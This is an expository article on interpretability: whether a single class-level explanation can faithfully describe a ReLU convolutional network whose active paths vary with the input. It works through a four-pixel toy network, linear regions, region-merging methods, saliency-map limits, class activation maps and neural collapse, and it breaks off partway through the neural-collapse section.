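# Can one explanation per class describe a convolutional network whose active paths change with the input?

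## How a convolutional network scores a class, and what a class-level explanation claims

A convolutional neural network takes the pixel values of an image and returns one number, called the class score or logit, for each class it can assign, such as "terrier" or "church". A last step, the softmax, converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one, and the network assigns the image to the class with the highest score. During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights over many labelled images until the right class usually scores highest.

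Nobody chooses those weights by hand, so people who rely on such a network often want to know why an image got its score. An input-level explanation accounts for the output on one image, while a class-level explanation is one fixed account for every input that the network assigns to a class. Most convolutional networks contain many switches whose settings depend on the image, so two photographs of terriers can reach the same terrier score through different parts of the network. Researchers disagree about whether one explanation can cover both. Part of the disagreement is about arithmetic, which can be shown with an image of four pixels.

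### From pixels to a class score

A convolutional layer slides filters, which are small grids of weights, over the image. At each position, it multiplies the pixel values under a filter by the filter's weights, adds up the products and usually adds a constant, the bias. Each unit computes one of these sums, and the units that apply the same filter at different positions make up a channel. A layer that applies 64 filters at 56 × 56 positions has 64 channels but 200,704 units. A statement about a channel ("this filter responded somewhere") is much weaker than a statement about a unit ("this filter responded in the top left corner"). Later layers apply their filters to the channels of the layer before. In *Mad Max*, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018) write each convolution as multiplication by a large matrix in which the same few weights recur from row to row, so the layer has far fewer weights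 to train than one that connects every input to every unit.

A rectified linear unit (ReLU) follows each sum, passing on a positive number unchanged and outputting zero otherwise. Without such a step, all the layers would reduce to a single affine function, with one weight per pixel plus a constant, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum. Many networks also use max pooling, which shrinks a layer by keeping only the largest value in each small block of positions. A final weighted sum for each class gives the class scores.

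Take a network for images of four pixels in a row, with values from 0 (black) to 3 (white). It has two filters, each two pixels wide. "Right minus left" subtracts the left pixel from the right one, and "left minus right" does the opposite. Each filter fits at three positions, so there are two channels and six units. A ReLU follows each unit, and the class score is the sum of the six results. Where the right pixel is brighter by 3, "right minus left" yields 3 and "left minus right" yields −3, which the ReLU turns into 0. The two channels together thus contribute the absolute difference at each position:

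$$s(x) = |x_2 - x_1| + |x_3 - x_2| + |x_4 - x_3|$$

Suppose the network assigns an image to the class "edge" when this score is above zero. Image A = (0,0,3,3) is dark on the left and bright on the right. Image B = (3,3,0,0) is A's mirror image, and Image C = (0,3,3,3) has its edge one pixel further left than A's. All three score 3.

### Gates and linear regions

For a given image each ReLU is either on or off. This state is its gate, written 1 or 0. Multiplying a unit's input by its gate gives exactly the output of the ReLU, so the ReLUs of a whole layer amount to a diagonal matrix with the gates on the diagonal. Satkiewicz (2025), in *Pulling back the curtain on ReLU networks*, writes a network in this way, as weight matrices with gate matrices between them. For two hidden layers with weight matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$, biases $b_1$ and $b_2$, gate matrices $G_1(x)$ and $G_2(x)$, and final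 weights $w$ and bias $b$ for one class, the class score is

$$s(x) = w^\top G_2(x)\,\big(W_2\,G_1(x)\,(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2\big) + b$$

Multiplying out the brackets gives

$$s(x) = \underbrace{w^\top G_2 W_2 G_1 W_1}_{\text{effective weights}}\,x \;+\; \underbrace{w^\top G_2 W_2 G_1 b_1 + w^\top G_2 b_2 + b}_{\text{one number}}$$

After training, only the gate matrices depend on the image. If they are fixed at their values for one image, the matrices to the left of $x$ multiply out to a single row with one number per pixel, the remaining terms add up to a constant, and the network becomes an affine function. The row holds the effective weights and equals the gradient of the class score. It gives the rate at which the score rises as each pixel brightens, as long as no gate flips. Sudjianto, Knauth and colleagues (2020), in *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks*, prove this for any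 number of hidden layers. For convolutional networks with max pooling, Balestriero and Baraniuk add a matrix for each pooling layer, which selects the largest value in each block and so also varies with the image.

The list of all gates for one input is its activation pattern, and the inputs that share a pattern form a linear region, on which the network computes a single affine function. Sudjianto and colleagues show that these regions are convex, have flat sides, do not overlap and together fill the input space. Not every possible pattern occurs. Their toy network has two inputs and six hidden units, which would allow 64 patterns, but it has only 22 regions. The four-pixel network also has six gates, but its two filters can never both be on at the same position, which leaves 27 patterns.

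| Image | Pixels | Unit that is on | Effective weights | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0,0,3,3) | right minus left, pixels 2 and 3 | (0,−1,1,0) | 3 |
| B | (3,3,0,0) | left minus right, pixels 2 and 3 | (0,1,−1,0) | 3 |
| C | (0,3,3,3) | right minus left, pixels 1 and 2 | (−1,1,0,0) | 3 |
| Midpoint of A and B | (1.5,1.5,1.5,1.5) | none | (0,0,0,0) | 0 |

The network has no biases. Finkel, Fu and Wu (2026) note in *Canonical activation patterns and ReLU pattern varieties* that in this case the regions are cones and the affine functions have no constant term. For instance, doubling the contrast of A would double the score without changing any gate. The two dark pixels of A are equal neighbours, so both filters yield exactly zero there. This puts A on a border between regions, where the gradient is, strictly speaking, undefined. Counting a zero as "off" resolves this. Counting it as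 "on" would give the same effective weights, because the two filters would switch on together and their weights would cancel.

The table also shows why the difference between a unit and a channel matters. A and C use different units of the same channel, while A and B use different channels at the same position. If the network max-pooled each channel over its three positions before summing, A and C would both give (3,0) and be identical from that layer on, although the 3 came from different pixels.

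### The same score as a sum over paths

Multiplying the matrices out completely gives another exact form of the score. A path is a chain of units, one per layer, from a pixel to the output, and it is active when every gate on it is on. The score is a sum over all paths:

$$s(x) = \sum_{\text{paths } p} (\text{pixel value at the start of } p) \times (\text{product of weights along } p) \times (\text{product of gates along } p)$$

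In the four-pixel network, each of the six units takes in two pixels, so there are twelve paths. For A, only the two paths through "right minus left" at pixels 2 and 3 are active. The path from pixel 2 contributes 0 × (−1) and the path from pixel 3 contributes 3 × 1, so the sum is 3. For B, two other paths from the same two pixels are active. For networks with biases, *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations* (Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues, 2024) adds paths that start at a hidden unit.

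In the path form, training fixes the products of weights, so they are the same for every image. The image enters only through its pixel values and the gates, which is why some authors read the sum as a linear model whose inputs are paths. The path form also removes an ambiguity in the weights. Doubling the weights going into a ReLU and halving those coming out changes the individual weights but not the function the network computes. Gonon and colleagues show that the path products and the gates do not change either. However, the number of paths grows as the product of the layers' widths, so a deep network has orders of magnitude more paths than weights, too many to list.

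Their result holds for networks with convolution, pooling, batch normalisation and skip connections (links that carry a layer's input past it), which includes the image classifiers AlexNet, VGG and ResNet. It does not extend to attention, the central mechanism of transformer networks. The exact formula also does not cover smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid, though Balestriero and Baraniuk show that piecewise affine networks can approximate these functions as closely as desired.

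An explanation can use this algebra in either way. Some methods compute the affine function of each region, while *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) uses the states of smaller sets of hidden units to break the explanation of one input into parts. A subnetwork is a chosen set of units together with the paths through them. Some papers call this a "pathway".

### What a single template misses

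Balestriero and Baraniuk call the effective weights a template, because the class score is their inner product with the image, plus a constant. In a ReLU network this template depends on the image. A linear classifier has no gates, so it has exactly one template per class. In *CS231n Notes 1 2 Linear Classification* (2017), a copy of notes for a Stanford course, the template for "horse" appears to have two heads, because the training images contain horses facing left and right. The template for "car" is red and merges cars of all colours seen from all sides.

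For the four-pixel images, the effective weights of A and B average to (0,0,0,0), a template that gives every image the same score. Combining the weights differently would not solve the problem, because no fixed affine template can score A, B and their midpoint correctly. The value of an affine function halfway between two points is the average of its values at those points, so a template that scored A and B correctly would give their midpoint a score of 3. The midpoint is a flat grey image whose true score is 0.

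A template can still look right on members of the class. The weights (1,0,1,0) give A, B and C the correct score of 3. But they also give 3 to flat grey, which has no edge, and 0 to (0,3,0,0), which the network scores at 6. Agreement on a few class members is therefore poor evidence that a template describes what the network computes.

Something like the four-pixel arrangement occurs in at least one full-sized network. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) traced the weights between units in InceptionV1, a classifier of everyday photographs. They found two mirrored pathways for dog heads, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right, which run separately over three layers and inhibit each other. Units in a later layer respond to heads facing either way. They call this pattern "unioning over cases", and remark that the network could have used a cruder detector for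 eyes, fur and snout in any arrangement. They also mention more direct connections that bypass the two pathways, and they left testing their account by editing the weights to later work. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) studied the same network with sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite a layer's activity as a small number of active features. It reported features that respond only to animals facing one way or standing on one side of the picture.

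The units at the end of the dog-head circuit resemble the statement "one filter or the other responds somewhere", which is true of every member of the four-pixel network's class and which a sentence can express although no template can.

### Four forms of class-level explanation

One form of class-level explanation is an image made by feature visualisation, which adjusts pixels step by step to make a chosen unit or class score as high as possible. The result serves as a picture of what the unit or class responds to. Olah and colleagues admit that the picture for one of their dog-head units has impossible geometry, but they still value it as causal evidence because everything in it is there to make the unit fire more. The claim that photographs of the class raise the score in the same way needs separate support. In the four-pixel network, the images (0,3,0,3) and (3,0,3,0) tie for the highest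 possible score, 9. The image (0,3,0,3) switches on three units, but not the one unit that A relies on.

Explaining a class with a weight vector over pixels makes the stronger claim that each pixel counts for or against the class by the same amount, whatever the rest of the image contains. The template (1,0,1,0) is one such explanation.

Explaining a class with a subnetwork means claiming that the network uses certain units and paths to score the class and that the others could be removed. Researchers usually find a subnetwork by removing connections and keeping those that preserve some output on a chosen set of images, and the result can depend a good deal on which images they choose. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) describes a feature that responds both to terriers and to metal cylinders. Pruning for each kind of image left a different subnetwork. When the researchers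 instead split the same images into two random halves, the two subnetworks overlapped closely, so the difference came from the kind of image and not from the pruning procedure.

A list of concepts contains things that people recognise, such as fur, a snout or a floppy ear. Inside the network, a concept may correspond to a single unit or to a direction, which is a weighted combination of the units in one layer. One unit can also respond to several concepts. Olah and colleagues report that a unit in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. For the four-pixel class, the list would be "brightness rises somewhere, or brightness falls somewhere".

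### Three tests

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the network computes, which can be tested in three ways. An explanation passes the prediction test if it gives the right score for images that weren't used to make it. It passes the intervention test if changing the things it names changes the score as it implies. In Olah and colleagues' version of this test, someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights. An explanation passes the use test if it names what the network relied on for each image. An explanation can pass one test and fail another, and much of the dispute over class-level explanations comes from people having different tests in mind.

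The subnetwork made up of the three units that are on for A, B or C gives all three images their full score of 3. It fails the prediction test on (0,0,0,3), whose score drops from 3 to 0, because the edge between the last two pixels depends on a unit outside the subnetwork. Keeping all six units fixes the prediction failure, since the subnetwork is then the whole network, but it fails the use test because five of the six units were off for A.

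The statement "either filter responds somewhere" is better for prediction because it is true of every image in the class and no image outside it, although it doesn't give the value of the score. Deleting both channels reduces the score of every image in the class to zero, as the statement implies. Deleting only "right minus left" reduces A and C to zero and leaves B at 3, but the statement can't be used to predict which images will lose their score. For any image with one edge, only one of the two filters responds, so half of the statement doesn't apply.

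The formula "add up the absolute differences between neighbours" is also a fixed description of the class, and it predicts every score exactly. A single exact description can therefore exist even though affine templates fail. This one is short because the network is tiny and regular. For a classifier with millions of weights, the corresponding formula is the network written out in full, which nobody would accept as an explanation. The open question is whether a description much shorter than the network, and still the same for every image of a class, can pass the tests well enough to be useful.

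### Three views

One view is that an explanation can be exact only for a single image or the images in its linear region, because the effective weights change whenever the gates do. A second view is that one explanation per class is attainable, because most differences between activation patterns have little effect on the class, or disappear when the network is described at a coarser level than individual units. A third view is that a class needs several explanations, one for each group of images whose score is computed through the same part of the network.

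The four-pixel images fit all three, depending on what counts as "the same part". If each unit is a separate part, A, B and C need three explanations. If each channel is a part, they need two, because A and C share a channel. If "either filter responds somewhere" is specific enough, one explanation is sufficient.

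## The case that exact explanations change with the input

A ReLU network applies an affine classifier within each linear region of its input space. Each classifier matches the network exactly inside its own region but generally not outside it, so an exact explanation must be tied to a region rather than a class. The hidden units determine the borders between regions, which need not follow the borders between classes. Images of one class may therefore be spread over many regions, and a single region may also contain images of several classes.

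The argument is sound, but how much it matters in practice depends on how many regions the images of a class occupy and how much the affine functions of those regions differ.

### Reading off the classifier of one region

Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018) turned the argument into a procedure, OpenBox, in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*. OpenBox runs an image through the network, records the activation pattern and computes the region's affine function for each class. It then finds the region's borders. Inside a region, the input to every hidden unit is an affine function of the pixels, so each unit's on or off state gives one linear inequality in the pixel values. Many of these inequalities are redundant because they don't form part of the region's border, and OpenBox discards them. The remaining inequalities explain why the image lies in its region,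 and the effective weights explain the score it gets there. OpenBox repeats this for all training images and stores a new classifier for each new activation pattern.

In the four-pixel network, the image (0,1,3,2) gets brighter over the first three pixels and then darker, so its score is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. Its effective weights are (−1,0,2,−1). Three of the six inequalities repeat the other three, which leaves $x_1 < x_2$, $x_2 < x_3$ and $x_4 < x_3$. The full explanation is that, while these three inequalities hold, the third pixel counts double toward the class and the first and last count against it. A picture of the weights alone would hide the role of the second pixel, which has a weight of zero but appears in two of the inequalities.

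Chu and colleagues tested OpenBox on two small fully connected networks, in which every unit takes input from the whole previous layer. The first network distinguished ankle boots from bags, and the second distinguished coats from pullovers, in 28 × 28-pixel greyscale images. Each was trained on 4,000 images per class. The paper describes hidden layers of eight and two units, but a later table refers to an eleventh unit in the first hidden layer, so the stated sizes may be wrong. Ten hidden units allow 1,024 activation patterns. The training images occupied 78 regions in the first network and 23 in the second.

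They also trained versions whose weights had to be non-negative and mostly zero. In the version for boots and bags, the training images occupied only three regions, and one of these held 3,991 of the 4,000 boots and 3,997 of the 4,000 bags. In the version for coats and pullovers, the largest of 18 regions held over 98% of the images. In each version, a single affine function was therefore an exact explanation for almost every image of both classes. This confirms that regions are not the same as classes, but it doesn't support the idea that exact explanations must vary much from image to image. However, the tasks were easy. Logistic regression, which has a single set of weights, correctly classified 99.7% of the test images of boots and bags. On coats and pullovers, it classified 83.9% correctly, compared with 86.7% for the constrained network.

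In the unconstrained networks, about half of the sampled test images had exactly the same effective weights as their nearest neighbour. Chu and colleagues also compared OpenBox with LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the network's outputs on altered copies of an image. Blacking out the pixels with the largest weights changed the constrained networks' predictions more when the weights came from OpenBox than when they came from LIME. But the weights don't reliably predict the size of the change, because blacking out pixels may move the image into a region with different weights.

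### How many regions the data occupy

Sudjianto and colleagues' "unwrapping" procedure uses the same algebra and also starts from the activation patterns of the training data. Three of their five networks had four hidden layers, and their data were mostly tables of numbers. The table below compares their region counts with those from OpenBox.

| Task | Hidden units | Training inputs | Occupied regions | Source |
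|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boots or bags | 8 + 2 | 8,000 | 78 | Chu and colleagues |
| Boots or bags, constrained weights | 8 + 2 | 8,000 | 3 | Chu and colleagues |
| Coats or pullovers | 8 + 2 | 8,000 | 23 | Chu and colleagues |
| Coats or pullovers, constrained weights | 8 + 2 | 8,000 | 18 | Chu and colleagues |
| A wave with one input | 4 × 40 | 1,600 | 64 | Sudjianto and colleagues |
| Two concentric circles | 4 × 40 | 1,600 | 530 | Sudjianto and colleagues |
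| Boston house prices | 2 × 20 | about 400 | 155 | Sudjianto and colleagues |
| Credit records with 35 variables | 4 × 40 | about 7,900 | 7,423 | Sudjianto and colleagues |
| Mortgage defaults | 2 × 5 | about 6,600 | 62 | Sudjianto and colleagues |

For the credit records, the network had nearly as many occupied regions as training records, so almost every record had its own exact explanation. Of these regions, 98.2% contained one record or records of only one class. Sudjianto and colleagues treat such regions as a sign of overfitting and consider their affine functions unreliable. The functions still describe the network exactly, but one or two records can hardly determine 35 weights, so the weights may reflect chance in training more than anything about borrowers.

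None of these networks was convolutional, and none classified photographs. The credit network had 160 hidden units, whereas a single convolutional layer can have over 200,000. In a network of that size, two different photographs are unlikely ever to share a region. But we can't infer much from this about how differently the network treats them, because images in different regions may differ in the state of only one gate.

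### Splitting the explanation of one image

Even within a region, the effective weights can hide how the network arrives at the score, because they are sums over all active paths, and paths with opposite effects cancel. *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) illustrates this with a two-input network. One hidden unit computes $x_2 - x_1$ and raises the score, while another computes $x_1 + x_2 - 4$ and lowers it. At the point (1,4) both are on, and the effective weights are (−2,0). The second input seems irrelevant, although it raises the score through one unit and lowers it by the same amount through the other.

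The proposed remedy is to explain the score through selected subnetworks. Starting at the last hidden layer, an algorithm multiplies each unit's activity by its effect on every class score and keeps the units that most favour the chosen class. It repeats this layer by layer down to a chosen depth, below which it uses the ordinary affine function of the whole network. Dropping units makes the explanation clearer, but the decomposition is exact only if it includes every active path. In the example, the first unit contributes 3, the second −1 and the biases 1, which gives the true score of 3. The algorithm keeps the first unit and drops the second, so its explanation sums to 4.

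The researchers applied the method to two convolutional networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-18, on ten classes of photographs. In one picture of a fox, one subnetwork highlighted the eyes and another highlighted an ear. VGG-16 had classified a picture of a mantis as "prison", and the subnetwork for "prison" highlighted a background that resembled bars.

They also compared heat maps with an insertion test, in which they added pixels to a blank image in order of importance and recorded how quickly the network's performance recovered. Higher scores are better. The raw effective weights, which are exact, scored lowest of the seven maps in all three networks tested.

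| Network | Effective weights | Weight × pixel value | Selected subnetwork |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.822 | 0.883 | 0.936 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.580 | 0.689 | 0.805 |
| Small network for CIFAR-10 (tiny photographs) | 0.518 | 0.742 | 0.833 |

The results were less clear when the researchers removed pixels from the full image instead. The subnetwork maps did slightly worse than the best rival on VGG-16 and ResNet-18, and worse than the raw effective weights on the small network. Still, the insertion results show that an explanation that is exact near one image can be a poor guide to larger changes. Effective weights describe small changes around that image, while a half-empty image lies many regions away.

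One result in the paper's appendix supports class-level explanations. When the researchers built subnetworks for every image, the algorithm selected certain units for nearly all images of a class and others almost never, and the often-selected units differed between huskies and red foxes. They show this for two late layers and three classes. The selection rule may explain part of the overlap, since it tends to select units with a strong effect on the class score. In the last hidden layer, those effects are the same for every image.

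### What one number per pixel cannot carry

Heat maps like these are also called saliency maps: they assign one number to each pixel. Srinivas and Fleuret proved a theorem in 2019 about what such maps can do for piecewise linear models, and it may look like a decisive argument for the input-level view. It concerns two conditions:

- **Completeness.** A fixed rule, the same for every network, recovers the class score from the map and the image. The map thus accounts for the whole output.
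- **Weak dependence.** The map is the same for all images in a linear region, so that the image affects the map only through its region.

The theorem states that, in general, no saliency map can meet both conditions. The conflict comes from the constant in the affine function. On region $r$, the score of an image with $d$ pixels is

$$s(x) = w_r^\top x + b_r$$

The score therefore depends on $d$ weights and one constant, which makes $d+1$ numbers, while the map has room for $d$.

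An "image" of one pixel is enough to show the problem. Take two networks:

$$s_1(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-1), \qquad s_2(x) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$$

At $x = 2$, both networks have an effective weight of 0, but their scores are 1 and 2. If the map shows the effective weight, the map and the image are the same for both networks, so no rule can recover both scores from them. The map could instead show the constant, which is 1 for the first network and 2 for the second. But that fails at $x = 0.5$, where both constants are 0 and the scores are 0.5 and 1. A single number can't represent both the weight and the constant, except through tricks such as packing two numbers into the digits of one.

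The constants come from the bias of −1 inside the second ReLU of each network. In a network without biases, every constant is zero and the effective weights satisfy both conditions. In the four-pixel network, for example, multiplying each pixel value of any image by its effective weight and adding the products gives the score.

Methods can get around the theorem for networks with biases in two ways. OpenBox and unwrapping report the constant alongside the weights, so their explanations are complete and fixed within a region, but they include a constant as well as a map. Other methods give up weak dependence and spread the constant over the pixels in a way that varies from image to image.

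A class-level heat map is the same for every image of the class, including all those within any one region, so the theorem rules out recovering exact scores from a single map per class in networks with biases. This limit doesn't depend on gates, because it also applies to a linear classifier with a bias, which has only one region and whose map can't include the constant either. Yet one explanation per class, consisting of the weights and the constant, describes that classifier exactly. A fixed affine template fails in a ReLU network because different regions have different weights, as the four-pixel images showed without any biases. The theorem doesn't rule out a nearly complete map, and it doesn't cover subnetworks, lists of concepts or formulas.

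### Whether regions can be merged

A more serious challenge to the input-level view is that many regions may compute almost the same function. Two adjoining regions usually differ in one gate. At their border, the input to that unit is zero, so the score doesn't jump when the unit switches on. The effective weights do jump, by

$$w_{\text{new}} - w_{\text{old}} = a\,u$$

where $u$ is the gradient of the unit's input with respect to the pixels and $a$ is the rate at which the class score rises with the unit's output. If $a$ is close to zero, the two regions have nearly the same explanation. The jump can also be large. A count of regions doesn't distinguish between these cases.

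Sudjianto and colleagues took the affine function of each network's largest region and applied it to the whole training set. They measured its performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random member of one class above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the mortgage network, this single function had an AUC of 0.834, against 0.848 for the full network with its 62 regions, so it was nearly enough to rank the borrowers. For the concentric circles, the AUC was 0.498, about chance, because a straight line can't separate a circle from a ring around it.

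They then ran an algorithm that merges neighbouring regions with similar weights and constants into groups, adds small groups to the nearest large one, and fits a new linear model to the data in each group. Across 100 repetitions, the credit network shrank to an average of 1.55 groups, and its test AUC rose from 0.800 to 0.805. The circles network ended with 9.4 groups, and its AUC fell from 0.917 to 0.872. The mortgage network went from 62 regions to three groups, and its test AUC rose from 0.832 to 0.839.

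For the credit data, one or two merged models could replace 7,423 exact explanations without any loss of accuracy. But the researchers both fitted and scored the merged models on the true outcomes. The comparison therefore shows that a few linear models can do the task about as well as the network, but not that they give each borrower the same score as the network, as a faithful explanation would have to. The mortgage check is better evidence of faithfulness because it used the network's own function unaltered, although the AUC compares only rankings.

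A different approach keeps every region and organises the regions in a decision tree. *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm for this, called RENTT. Each level of the tree represents one hidden unit. Each branching point tests whether a weighted sum of all the inputs exceeds zero, which determines that unit's gate. The weights in the test depend on the gates above it. Each leaf holds the affine function for one activation pattern. A complete tree would double in width with every unit, so RENTT builds only the branches that the available data reach.

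On those data, the tree and the network give the same outputs up to rounding error. If a new input has an activation pattern that the tree lacks, RENTT must go back to the original network to add the branch. The tree is exact but large, because it tests one unit after another and has a leaf for every occupied region. Monke and colleagues concede that such trees are too complex for people to understand directly. However, they report that some of their networks were linear across all the data, which suggests that those networks were larger than the task required.

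To get a readable summary, they calculate each input's importance, either within a region or averaged over all occupied regions. Averaging brings back the problem with templates. One of their test networks had learnt the absolute value of a single number, with an effective weight of −1 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones. Their formula for an input's overall effect averages the regions' weights, so it would give zero, even though the output depends only on that input. Their formula for the overall contribution avoids this by averaging absolute values, but it doesn't show the direction of the effect in each region.

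The networks in these tests of importance had at most 64 and 32 units in their two hidden layers, and the data were tables or simple functions. Monke and colleagues extrapolate from the memory use of small networks that 10,000 hidden units would require between 31 and 630 gigabytes. A single convolutional layer can have twenty times as many units. Monke and colleagues also derive the equations for convolution and max pooling, where a pooling block of four values adds six comparisons to the tree, but their program handles only fully connected networks. Neither they nor Sudjianto and colleagues have shown that the regions of a convolutional network for photographs reduce to a manageable number of explanations. In small networks on tables of numbers, the explanations were almost entirely redundant for the credit records but showed real differences for the circles, so these results don't settle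 which to expect for photographs.

### Smooth activation functions

Some networks replace the ReLU with a smooth function, so no region is exactly affine. A common choice is the GELU, which multiplies its input $z$ by $\Phi(z)$, the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. $\Phi(z)$ is close to 1 for strongly positive inputs and close to 0 for strongly negative ones, so it acts as a gate that can be partly open.

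If GELUs replace the ReLUs in the four-pixel network, the weights of image A = (0,0,3,3) depend on its contrast:

| Brightness of the last two pixels | Score | Gradient at the third pixel |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.30 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 2.99 | 1.02 |
| 6 | 6.00 | 1.00 |

A ReLU would give a weight of 1 in all three rows, but a GELU's weight changes continuously, so even two versions of one image that differ only in contrast need separate explanations.

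There are also two possible sets of weights, which are the same for ReLUs. The first is the gradient, which gives the right slope at an image but generally needs an added constant to give the right score, even in a network without biases. The second comes from holding the partly open gates at their current values and multiplying out the matrices as before. For A, this second set gives the third pixel a weight of 0.997 and reproduces the score of 2.99 without a constant, but it gives the wrong slope because the gates' values change with the pixels.

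With a smooth activation such as the GELU, the explanation depends even more on the input, because each affine function belongs to a single image. There is no longer a region within which one explanation is exactly right, but one can still be approximately right. For inputs above 3 or below −3, the GELU differs from the ReLU by about 0.004 at most, so images that keep all units well away from zero still share nearly the same affine function. Another option is to replace the smooth curve with straight segments, which Monke and colleagues allow for in RENTT. They note that adding segments improves the approximation but makes the tree exponentially larger.

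Someone has to decide how much error is acceptable. If an explanation that changes with the input may be slightly wrong for the images it covers, a class-level explanation can't be rejected merely for being inexact, and the two have to be compared by the size of their errors.

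## The case for one fixed explanation per class

The effective weights on pixels change from region to region, so a fixed explanation of a class has to describe the score in other terms. In many convolutional networks, the outputs of the final channels are an obvious choice, because the last step computes every class score from them using weights that stay fixed after training.

### Fixed weights on the final channels

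Early convolutional networks passed the outputs of the last convolutional layer through several fully connected layers before scoring the classes. *Network In Network* (2013) replaced those layers with global average pooling, which reduces each channel to its average over all positions. ResNet, DenseNet and the Inception networks also end in global average pooling, followed by one linear layer that takes a weighted sum of the averages for each class:

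$$s_c(x) = \sum_k w_{c,k}\,F_k(x) + b_c, \qquad F_k(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{p} f_k(p,x)$$

Here $f_k(p,x)$ is the output of channel $k$ at position $p$ for image $x$, $N$ is the number of positions, and $F_k(x)$ is the channel average. The weights $w_{c,k}$ and the constant $b_c$ are the same for every image. No ReLU follows the pooling, so no gate can alter this step. The weights and the constant are therefore an exact class-level explanation of how the score depends on the final channels. ResNet-50 has 2,048 of these weights and one constant per class.

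The four-pixel network has the same form. Each of its two channels has three positions, so its score is $3F_1 + 3F_2$. Images A and C have channel averages of (1,0), B has (0,1), and all three score 3. The grey midpoint of A and B has averages of (0,0) and scores 0. A fixed pair of weights over channels can score A, B and their midpoint correctly because the weights are applied after the ReLUs, whereas no fixed template over pixels could.

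Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, used these weights to show where in an image the score comes from. Pooling and weighting are both sums, so their order doesn't matter:

$$s_c(x) = b_c + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{p}\underbrace{\sum_k w_{c,k}\,f_k(p,x)}_{\text{class activation map at } p}$$

The class activation map divides the class score, apart from the constant, exactly among the positions of the last layer. In one photograph, the map for "dome" highlighted the round upper part of a building, while the map for "palace" highlighted the flat lower part. The method combines a fixed explanation for each class (the weights) with one for each input (the map). But the division is exact only at the last layer. Zhou and colleagues stretch a map of 14 × 14 positions to the size of the photograph, although each position depends, through many layers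 of gates, on a larger patch of the image than it covers in the stretched map. A bright spot is therefore only a rough guide to which pixels mattered.

### Why VGG has no fixed channel weights

VGG networks have two hidden fully connected layers after the last convolutional layer. The ReLUs in those layers make the effect of a channel depend on the image. A small example is a network whose score is

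$$s = \mathrm{ReLU}(F_1 - F_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(F_2 - F_1)$$

Increasing $F_1$ raises the score when the channel averages are (3,0) but lowers it when they are (0,3), so no single weight for the first channel is right in both cases. VGG also feeds each position of each channel into the hidden layers separately, instead of averaging first.

VGG has fixed class weights on the units of its last hidden layer, but each unit mixes all channels and positions. The weights therefore don't provide a map of the image or show which channels matter for a class.

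Zhou and colleagues avoided this problem by removing the hidden layers, adding a convolutional layer with global average pooling, and training the modified network further. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the change raised VGG's error from 31.2% to 33.4%. The error of AlexNet, an older network that ends the same way, rose from 42.6% to 51.1%, or to 44.9% with two extra convolutional layers. The new weights exactly describe the modified network, but they don't explain the original VGG, which computes its scores differently.

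### How much the weights explain

One objection is that fixed weights explain a class only in terms of the final channels, leaving open what those channels respond to. *Network In Network* is an extreme case because it has one final channel per class and feeds the channel averages directly into the softmax. The exact explanation for "church" is then that the church channel responded, which is true of every image the network calls a church and is therefore uninformative. Yet Zhou and colleagues measured the network's error on ImageNet at 41.9%, slightly lower than AlexNet's.

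*Do We Need Fully Connected Output Layers in Convolutional Networks?* (2020) compares learned final weights with three sets chosen in advance, one of which amounts to the same direct arrangement. Weights chosen before training can't contain anything the network has learned about churches, so all the knowledge in such a network is in the channels.

Learned weights can be more informative when many classes share the same channels. If one channel responded to fur and another to wheels, we could learn something about the class "terrier" from a positive weight on the first and a negative weight on the second. This requires each channel to respond to the same kind of thing in every image, which isn't guaranteed, since Olah and colleagues describe a unit that responds to both cat faces and car fronts. So the objection shows that the weights aren't a complete explanation. They could still be the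 last part of an explanation whose earlier parts might also be much the same across a class.

### What can count and what did count

Suppose a class has weights (2,2) on two channels. An image with channel averages (3,0) scores 2 × 3 + 2 × 0 = 6, and an image with (0,3) also scores 6. The weights are the same for both images, but the contributions (each weight times its channel average) are (6,0) for the first and (0,6) for the second. The weights therefore describe what can count toward the class, but the contributions are needed to identify what did count for a particular image.

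The weights predict both scores from the channel averages, so they pass the prediction test at this layer. They also determine how much the score falls when a channel loses a given amount of activity. But they fail the use test, because each image activated only one of the two channels.

One explanation could still cover what actually contributed to the network's decisions if all images of a class had nearly the same channel averages, because each channel's contribution would then be nearly the same across those images. There is evidence that training makes the averages more similar within a class.

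### Neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied what happens when training continues after a network already classifies practically all its training images correctly. They looked at the inputs to the final linear layer, which are the channel averages in ResNet and DenseNet. Let $h(x)$ be the list of these values for an image, $\mu_c$ its mean over the training images of class $c$, and $\mu$ the mean of the class means. Neural collapse is the name for four tendencies that appear together:

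- **Variability collapse.** The values for each training image approach the mean of its class, so $h(x) \to \mu_c$.
- **Equal spacing.** The vectors $\mu_c - \mu$ become equally long, and the angle between every two of them becomes the same. With $C$ classes, its cosine approaches $-1/(C-1)$, the widest spacing possible.
- **Alignment of weights and means.** The final weights for each class become proportional to $\mu_c - \mu$.
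- **Nearest mean.** The network assigns an image to the class whose mean is closest to $h(x)$.

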